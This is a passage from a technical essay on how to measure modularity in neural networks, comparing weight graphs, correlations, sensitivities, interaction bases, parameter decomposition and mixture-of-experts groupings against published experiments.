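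For linear networks, the triviality disappears if we also fix the input and output bases. Inputs and outputs usually have a meaning, such as pixels and categories. If the hidden layers had separate modules in some basis, the product of all the weight matrices would have no entries linking one module's inputs to another's outputs. The product doesn't depend on the hidden bases, so we can use it to test for modules without choosing one. For the rotated linear network, the product is the identity matrix, and there is a hidden basis with an n-cut of 0. For the network with outputs 2x1 + x2 and x1 + 2x2, every entry of the product is positive, so no hidden basis can split the network in two.

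In a nonlinear network, the ReLU units fix the basis of their own layers in the same way, up to order and scale. The basis can still be chosen in the linear spaces between those layers, but every matrix that reads from or writes to a given space must use the same basis for it.

We could also leave the linear spaces out of the graph. To connect the units of one feedforward layer in a transformer to those of a later one, we can multiply the weights that write to the residual stream by the weights that read from it. Any rotation of the stream cancels in the product. However, this misses any influence that passes through the attention heads and other layers in between.

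### The interaction basis

Bushnaq and colleagues instead define an interaction basis, using the network's behaviour on data to choose the directions in each layer. They start from degeneracy, the fact that many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, and describe three sources of it.

The interaction basis removes linear dependence between activations, such as that between the copies h1 and h2 in the four-unit network. It also removes linear dependence between gradients, which occurs when the later layers ignore some direction in the activations. It does not remove synchronised units.

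It does this with two tables. One is the covariance of the layer's activations, and the other is

$$M_{ij}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_o\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial f_i}\,\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial f_j},$$

where f_i is the layer's activation in direction i. This is output sensitivity before the absolute value, so the two tables correspond to an upstream measure and a downstream measure. The method finds a basis in which both are diagonal. Including the subtraction of the mean, which Bushnaq and colleagues added in a later version, the new coordinates are

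$$\hat f=\Lambda^{1/2}\,V\,(D^{1/2})^{+}\,U\,(f-\bar f).$$

The matrices apply from right to left. First, U rotates the activations to their principal components, the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance. Then (D^{1/2})⁺ drops the components that never vary and rescales the others to a variance of 1. V rotates the result so that M becomes diagonal. This second rotation keeps the directions uncorrelated and their variances equal, as any rotation would. Finally, Λ^{1/2} drops the directions that don't affect the output and scales the rest by how much they affect it.

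For the rotated linear network with input variances of 4 and 1, the interaction basis recovers x1 and x2 as separate directions, and the n-cut is 0 again. In general, making an invertible linear change to the layer beforehand does not alter the interaction basis, apart from reflections. The basis is not unique when entries of the diagonal form of M are equal. This happens in the same example when the inputs have equal variances, because all directions then vary and matter equally.

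More surprisingly, neither the input grouping nor the output grouping survives the two steps in the four-unit network. The first step drops the differences h1 − h2 and h3 − h4, which are always zero, leaving two directions, one for each input. Both outputs depend only on x1 + x2, so the second step drops the direction for x1 − x2. The one remaining direction is proportional to x1 + x2 − 3. This is a fair description of what the network computes on this data, since it adds two numbers and outputs the sum twice, but it doesn't show how the wiring divides the computation.

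Because both tables are diagonal, the new directions have no covariance or output sensitivity with each other. Neither measure can therefore group directions within a layer, so any modules have to come from the links between layers. In a linear network those links are also always diagonal, as in the previous subsection, because the method chooses a basis for the outputs too. A modular result is therefore informative only to the extent that the network is nonlinear. In a nonlinear network, different inputs switch on different units but the same basis has to be used for all of them, so a perfectly modular result is no longer guaranteed.

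### Degeneracy and the case for modules

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue heuristically that training should favour modular networks. Their argument draws on singular learning theory, according to which training tends towards more degenerate solutions because they occupy a larger region of low loss.

Suppose a network has two modules, and each has some direction in which its weights can change without affecting its behaviour. If the modules don't interact, moving along one free direction leaves the other free, so the network has at least as much freedom as the two modules combined. If the free directions interact, the network can have less freedom than that. For example, with the loss w1²w2², either weight can move away from zero while the other stays at zero, but moving both raises the loss, so the points with zero loss form a cross instead of filling a plane.

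If one module sends a few variables to the other, the free directions that remain safe are those that leave these variables unchanged. Each extra variable adds a constraint. Under further assumptions, including that the constraints are independent, Bushnaq and colleagues find that the cost of a connection grows with the logarithm of its strength w. For a loss cutoff ε, below which we treat two networks as behaving alike, it is proportional to

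$$\log\frac{w}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}},$$

and zero if w is below √ε. With ε = 0.0001, two connections of strength 0.1 cost as much as one of strength 1. An ordinary n-cut or Q would count the two weak connections as only a fifth as strong as the single one.

A selection theorem needs this kind of argument, but, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, this one holds the connections between the modules fixed and does not account for the freedom that comes from changing them. There may also be many more non-modular solutions than modular ones, or no modular solution with a low loss. The argument therefore supports a tendency towards modularity, other things being equal, but does not establish a theorem.

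### Testing the local interaction basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a variant based on each layer's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. They started at the last layer and worked backwards, using a version of activation times gradient to measure the links between directions in neighbouring layers. Their baseline was the principal component basis, which uses activations but no gradients. To see how sparse the links were, they removed the weakest until performance began to drop.

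They began with five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. These networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a good basis might give each frequency its own directions and modules. The local interaction basis was better than principal components at leaving out irrelevant directions. Across the five networks, the researchers found about 14 irrelevant directions in the middle layer with principal components but only 3 with the local interaction basis. It also needed fewer links across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the feedforward layer in only three. Its directions were not consistently purer in frequency. A search for high Q mostly separated the frequencies in one network, but the researchers had picked that network as their clearest example and tuned the search for it. The modules were less clear in the other networks, and the researchers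 concluded that their search was unreliable.

The results were best on CIFAR-10, where the networks had two hidden layers of 60 units. The local interaction basis needed fewer links than principal components in every layer of all five networks. In one network, 25 links between each pair of layers were enough to preserve good performance. The basis also isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, which principal components spread over several directions. When the researchers corrected this direction's value using the true label, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had interpreted the direction correctly. However, the networks were weak classifiers, since logistic regression on the raw pixels reaches about 41%.

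The method largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but principal components gave much the same result, and most of the other directions the researchers examined had no clear interpretation. They could remove 80% to 95% of the links in either basis while keeping the rise in loss below 0.1, and the new basis was only slightly sparser. The new basis was consistently sparser in the attention and feedforward layers of TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model. The researchers found no evidence of modularity in the language models' graphs.

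Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the underlying assumption was wrong. A basis for an n-dimensional layer has at most n directions, but a language model may represent many more features than that by letting their directions overlap, as long as few features are active at once. If so, the failure suggests that changing the basis of each layer won't be enough to find modules in language models, though the models may still have them.

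### Looking for parts in the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors, called components, that add up to it. It does not assume that the network's parts are groups of units or directions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the original method and points out that interpreting individual weights directly also assumes a basis, that of single parameters.

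Many sets of components add up to the same weights, so the methods need further requirements. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires that as few components as possible matter on any particular input, and that those components be enough to compute the output whichever of the others are kept or removed. The second requirement guards against treating a component as unimportant only because others happen to cancel it.

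The rotated linear network shows how this can succeed where a weight graph fails. Its first weight matrix is a sum of two parts:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part acts only on x1 and the second acts only on x2. We can split the second weight matrix in the same way, into a part that produces y1 and a part that produces y2. Joining the matching parts gives one component that maps x1 to y1 and another that maps x2 to y2. The components don't interfere with each other, even though each uses both hidden units. When x2 is zero, removing the second component doesn't change the output. If we rotated the hidden layer again, the components would rotate with it and still map x1 to y1 and x2 to y2.

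The data must contain such inputs, however. If x1 and x2 are never zero, both components matter for every input, and the requirement to use few components doesn't favor this split over the undivided network. Singular value decomposition also writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, but those parts are computed from the matrix alone, regardless of whether different inputs need different parts.

This approach has been hard to scale. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes the original method as impractical because of its computational cost and sensitivity to hyperparameters. The original picks a fixed number of components by estimating their influence on the output, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains. The stochastic version learns to predict which components matter on each input, and builds them from matrices that each read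 one direction and write one direction. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models better than the original did, but as of 2025 it had been applied only to models slightly larger and more complex than those decomposed before.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component by the activation features it reads and writes, and reports interpretable components in language models with billions of parameters, including Qwen-3-8B. It also links components in different attention heads when one reads what another has written.

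These connections could serve as the edges of a graph whose nodes are components rather than units. The graph's modularity score wouldn't depend on the basis of the hidden layers if the decomposition didn't. But a unit can contribute to many components, so the graph's modules would not partition the units, and we couldn't compare them directly with the groups found from weights, activations or gradients.

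## Deciding which measure answers the question

Each way of building the graph answers a different question about a network, so the right choice depends on what the groups are for. For each measure, the table lists the question it answers, a decision it suits and the groups it finds in the original four-unit network with independent inputs.

| Question | Measure | Decision it suits | Groups found |
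|---|---|---|---|
| How is this set of weights wired? | Weight graph | How to split the network between two chips | Input or output (tie) |
| Which units vary together on these inputs? | Correlation | How to summarise a layer in fewer numbers | Input |
| Which units respond to the same small input changes? | Input sensitivity | Which units to check when a sensor fails | Input |
| Which units affect the output alike? | Output sensitivity | Which units to edit for a given effect | Output |
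| Does the best change to one unit depend on another? | Hessian of the loss | Which units to adjust separately | Output (squared error) |

### Choosing by the decision

A weight graph describes how one particular set of weights is wired. An engineer who wants to run a network on two chips needs this information, because sending signals between chips takes time. In the four-unit network, both the input grouping and the output grouping require sending two numbers between the chips per example, so the tie in the weight graph is correct. The engineer should count connections instead of adding up their sizes, which also avoids the rescaling problem. The networks that Golechha and colleagues trained to keep nearly all of their squared weight inside groups should be fairly easy to split this way, whether or not the groups have separate sub-tasks.

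The product of weight, activation and gradient is a better guide than a weight graph to which connections can be deleted, as the silent unit h5 shows.

Correlations suit a researcher who wants to describe a layer with fewer numbers. In the four-unit network, replacing h1 and h2 with their average, and h3 and h4 with theirs, loses no information. Averaging h1 with h3 and h2 with h4 loses half of each unit's variance, because the averages are the same when x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 as when x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.

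The score's sensitivity to correlated inputs is an advantage for this purpose. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.75, a single average of all four units accounts for 87.5% of each unit's variance. The search for a high Q finds no split at that correlation, which is reasonable if the aim is a short summary. The summary would work less well on data where the inputs are less correlated.

Output sensitivity suits someone who plans to edit activations. Adding 1 to either h1 or h3 raises y1 by 1 and leaves y2 unchanged. Adding 1 to h2 raises y2 instead, although a researcher who relied on correlations might expect h1 and h2 to be interchangeable. Derivatives reliably predict the effects of small edits only, so testing a few edits of the intended size is worthwhile.

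The Hessian helps when someone plans several edits at once. Under squared error, the best change to h1 depends on h3 but not on h2 or h4, so two people could adjust {h1, h3} and {h2, h4} independently. Input sensitivity helps with faults in the inputs. A failure in the sensor that supplies x1 disturbs h1 and h2, however closely x1 and x2 usually move together.

Someone who wants to replace part of a network needs more than one of these measures. The part should have its own inputs and its own effects, so its units should form a group under both an upstream and a downstream measure. No pair of units in the four-unit network forms a group under both.

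### Networks with the wiring set by hand

Researchers can test how much wiring reveals about function by fixing the wiring in advance and seeing what the network learns. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two recurrent modules of 100 units each. Each module received its own handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore identify its own digit alone and needed only one bit of information from the other module, whether the other digit was odd or even.

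Within a module, every unit connected to every other. Between the modules, the network had only a fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Training could move these connections but not change their number. If each connection between hidden units counts as one edge, whatever its weight,

$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
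| 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,765 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1,100 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, each comparing a module's link to its own digit with its link to the other digit.

- They placed a narrow layer of five units between each module and its output. After training, they retrained only the weights that follow this layer, and tested how well the module could name each digit. Without the narrow layer, this test worked almost as well on modules with random recurrent weights, so it revealed nothing about what the modules had learned.
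- They froze the weights and searched for the 5% that were most useful for naming one digit, then counted how many of these lay in each module.
- They kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how strongly the module's activity in one example correlated with its activity in another.

On all three measures, modules became more specialised as the connections between them became sparser. But a network with a Q of 0.35 could have almost no specialisation. The measure based on selected weights rose only slowly until Q was about 0.4. The other two began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, when fewer than 100 connections remained in each direction.

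Lange and colleagues cited this study when they warned that even extremely sparse connections don't always keep functions separate. That is fair for a network with 5% of the possible connections, but the modules did specialise when the connections became sparse enough. The number of connections would also be a more informative scale for this experiment than Q. Going from 100 connections to one raises Q by only 0.01, although most of the change in two of the measures happens in that range.

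The thresholds probably depend on the task. Béna and Goodman suggest that specialisation may have required such sparse wiring because the modules needed to exchange only one bit. A task that required more communication might have a different threshold.

For the published version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Béna and Goodman used modules of 25 units. They kept their correlation-based measure and replaced the other two. For the first replacement, they trained a separate network to name a digit from a single module's activity. For the second, they trained an output layer to name both digits from both modules, then silenced one module to see which digit was named less accurately. Specialisation was still weak at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5.

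They also found that the same wiring can lead to different amounts of specialisation. When the two digits were strongly correlated, the modules did not specialise, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was lower and depended mainly on module size, with modules specialising when they were too small to identify both digits on their own.

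When each module had its own output and the answer came from the more confident one, one module often produced all the answers while the other supplied information. This is a division of labour, but the measures score it low because they test whether each module handles one digit.

Specialisation could also change while the network processed a single example. In networks with separate inputs and a shared output, specialisation dropped as soon as densely connected modules began to exchange signals, and with noisy inputs it kept falling at later steps. A score computed from the weights can't reflect this, because the weights are the same at every step.

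These networks are small and their tasks are simple, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure. But the results are good evidence against inferring separate functions from a moderately high Q, because the inference fails even when the researchers themselves divided the wiring into two modules.

### The same tests for both kinds of group

Hod and colleagues grouped units once by weights and once by correlations, then ran the same tests on both sets of groups. None of the tests uses Q or n-cut. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. In one test, they switched off a group and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. In another, they generated an image that excited the group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite all the units in a group, they probably detect related features.

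Two statistics summarise the results. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p_i, where p_i is group i's percentile among its random counterparts, with low values for the strongest results. Chance gives 0.98, and higher values mean that more groups than expected had unusually strong results. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a group's result and μ is the average for its random counterparts. Chance gives 1 for this measure. The table shows both statistics for the drop in accuracy, using groups from a graph of the whole network.

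| Network | Fisher, weights | Fisher, correlations | Effect, weights | Effect, correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.123 | 0.883 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.837 | 1.078 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.682 | 0.926 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.205 | 1.129 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.926 | 0.979 |

Weight-based groups did better than correlation-based groups on both the Fisher statistic and the effect measure in the fully connected digit classifier and VGG-16. Correlation-based groups did better on both in the convolutional digit classifier. In the other two networks, weight-based groups did better on the Fisher statistic and correlation-based groups did better on the effect measure.

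The statistics can disagree because a few very good groups can raise the Fisher statistic a lot. Suppose three groups in ten score better than all 19 of their random counterparts and the other seven score worse than all of theirs. The Fisher statistic is then 1.12, above chance, even though most groups are worse than random ones. Something like this probably happened when Hod and colleagues tested whether switching off a group hurt some image categories more than others. For weight-based groups in the CIFAR-10 network, the Fisher statistic was 2.12, but the effect measure was only 0.407.

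The Fisher statistic is therefore more useful to someone looking for a few groups worth studying, and the effect measure to someone who wants to treat every group in a partition as a module.

In the image test, correlation-based groups did clearly better than weight-based groups in the CIFAR-10 network, with a Fisher statistic of 2.34 against 1.46 and an effect measure of 1.327 against 0.871. This isn't very surprising, because units with strongly correlated activations should be easier to excite with one image. In VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, weight-based groups were slightly ahead, with a Fisher statistic of 1.91 against 1.87 and an effect measure of 1.061 against 1.046.

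Hod and colleagues call the lack of a clear overall winner somewhat unexpected, since weight-based groups use no information from running the network.

### Switching groups of units on and off

To convert an ordinary language model into a mixture of experts, engineers split the units in each feed-forward layer into groups called experts, and a router picks which experts to run for each input. This saves computation only if units that are needed together are in the same group, so we would expect activations to be a better guide than weights to how to group them.

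*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested this on T5-Large, a language model with 700 million parameters. The researchers divided its feed-forward layers into groups of 32 units, by clustering the units' incoming weights or by grouping units that were often active on the same inputs, and ran only 20% of the units. With a trained router, both groupings scored 87.5% on classifying pairs of sentences, compared with 84.1% for random groups and 89.5% for the full model. Weight-based groups were slightly better on classifying single sentences (95.9% against 95.4%), and co-activation groups were slightly better on reading comprehension (79.0% against 78.7%). The choice of grouping mattered more with a cruder router, which compared the input with the average incoming weights of each group. On sentence pairs, co-activation groups then scored 81.4%, random groups 75.9% and weight-based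 groups 66.3%. Zhang and colleagues rate co-activation best overall, but its advantage nearly disappears with the trained router.

*Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) reports a larger gap in a more recent model, Llama-2 7B. The model scored 44.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with activation-based groups, compared with 35.2% to 39.2% with k-means groupings. The activation-based version also had a shared expert that was always on, so the grouping may not explain the whole gap.

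Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that some units in language models are active across many kinds of task, while others are active mainly on related tasks. *ExpertWeaver*, their paper, puts the general units in shared experts and clusters only the specialised ones. Without shared experts, a partition has to assign each general unit to one module, even if the unit serves all of them.

*Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) argues for weights instead. It describes a way to shrink models that already have experts by recombining similar units. The results improved slightly when the comparison between units left out their gate weights, which control how strongly each unit responds to an input. Both versions of the comparison used weights, so this didn't test recorded activations. Merging units is also a different decision from grouping them into experts, because merged units have to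 do similar things, while units in the same expert only need to be useful at the same time.

Both approaches depend on an indirect guess about which groups will work. *DOT-MoE* (2026) instead learns the groups and the router together. When a decision has its own measure of success, such as accuracy with most units switched off, optimising that measure directly may be better than searching for a high modularity score.

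### Should the score depend on the data?

Some researchers think that a modularity score should measure the flow of information, and that weights are only a proxy for it. Their best argument is that weights affect the output only through the signals they carry. The silent unit h5 changes the n-cut without affecting the outputs on the data, so the n-cut must measure something other than the computation. The loss also depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, which suggests that a selection theorem should be about signals.

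Lange and colleagues add that modular wiring is useful only if it supports distinct functions, and that distinct functions often need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene. Strictly dividing the wiring could therefore hinder a sensible division of labour.

Defenders of weight-based measures can reply that training depends on more than the loss on the data. Penalties on weights favour some kinds of wiring over others, even when the outputs are the same, so a selection theorem may have to account for the wiring. There is also no established way to measure information flow in a trained network, and the AI Safety Camp team's interventional proposal remains largely untested.

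The strongest objection to measures based on data is that they depend on the inputs as well as the network. Correlated inputs made the four-unit network's modules disappear from the correlation graph, although the network had not changed. Anyone who plans to rely on a network's modules will want them to persist on untested inputs.

Many useful properties depend on conditions. A car's fuel consumption depends on the road and the speed, and engineers report it with the test conditions. Most weight-based scores also depend on how the network's units are scaled.

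Claims about every possible input need evidence from the weights, and data is needed to show how a network behaves in use. If no path of nonzero weights leads from one unit to another, the first can't influence the second on any input, which data alone could never establish as firmly. A small total weight gives no such guarantee, because rescaling can make an important connection look weak. If overwriting one unit changes another, the first does influence the second, whatever the weights look like. Finding no change on one dataset doesn't rule out an influence on other inputs, as h5 shows.

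### What to report with a score

A modularity score is hard to interpret without knowing the choices behind it. The table lists what a report should include, using the four-unit network's input grouping (Q = 0.50) as an example.

| Item | What to state | Four-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | The nodes, the edges and the method for choosing groups | Four hidden units, squared Pearson correlations, highest Q |
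| Inputs | The dataset and, for a recurrent network, the time step | x1 and x2 independent, each 1 or 2 with equal probability |
| Normalisation | How the score handles the scale of the units | Correlation, which rescaling doesn't change |
| Basis | Single units or other directions | Single units |
| Baseline | The score of shuffled or untrained versions | Average Q of 0.11 after shuffling activations |
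| Second measure | Its score and how well its groups agree | Output sensitivity: Q of 0.50, adjusted Rand index of −0.5 |

We get this baseline by shuffling each unit's four activations independently among the four cases and finding the best Q after each shuffle. Two in nine shuffles also give a Q of 0.5, the highest possible score for two groups, so in a network this small that score is only weak evidence that the units' activations form modules.
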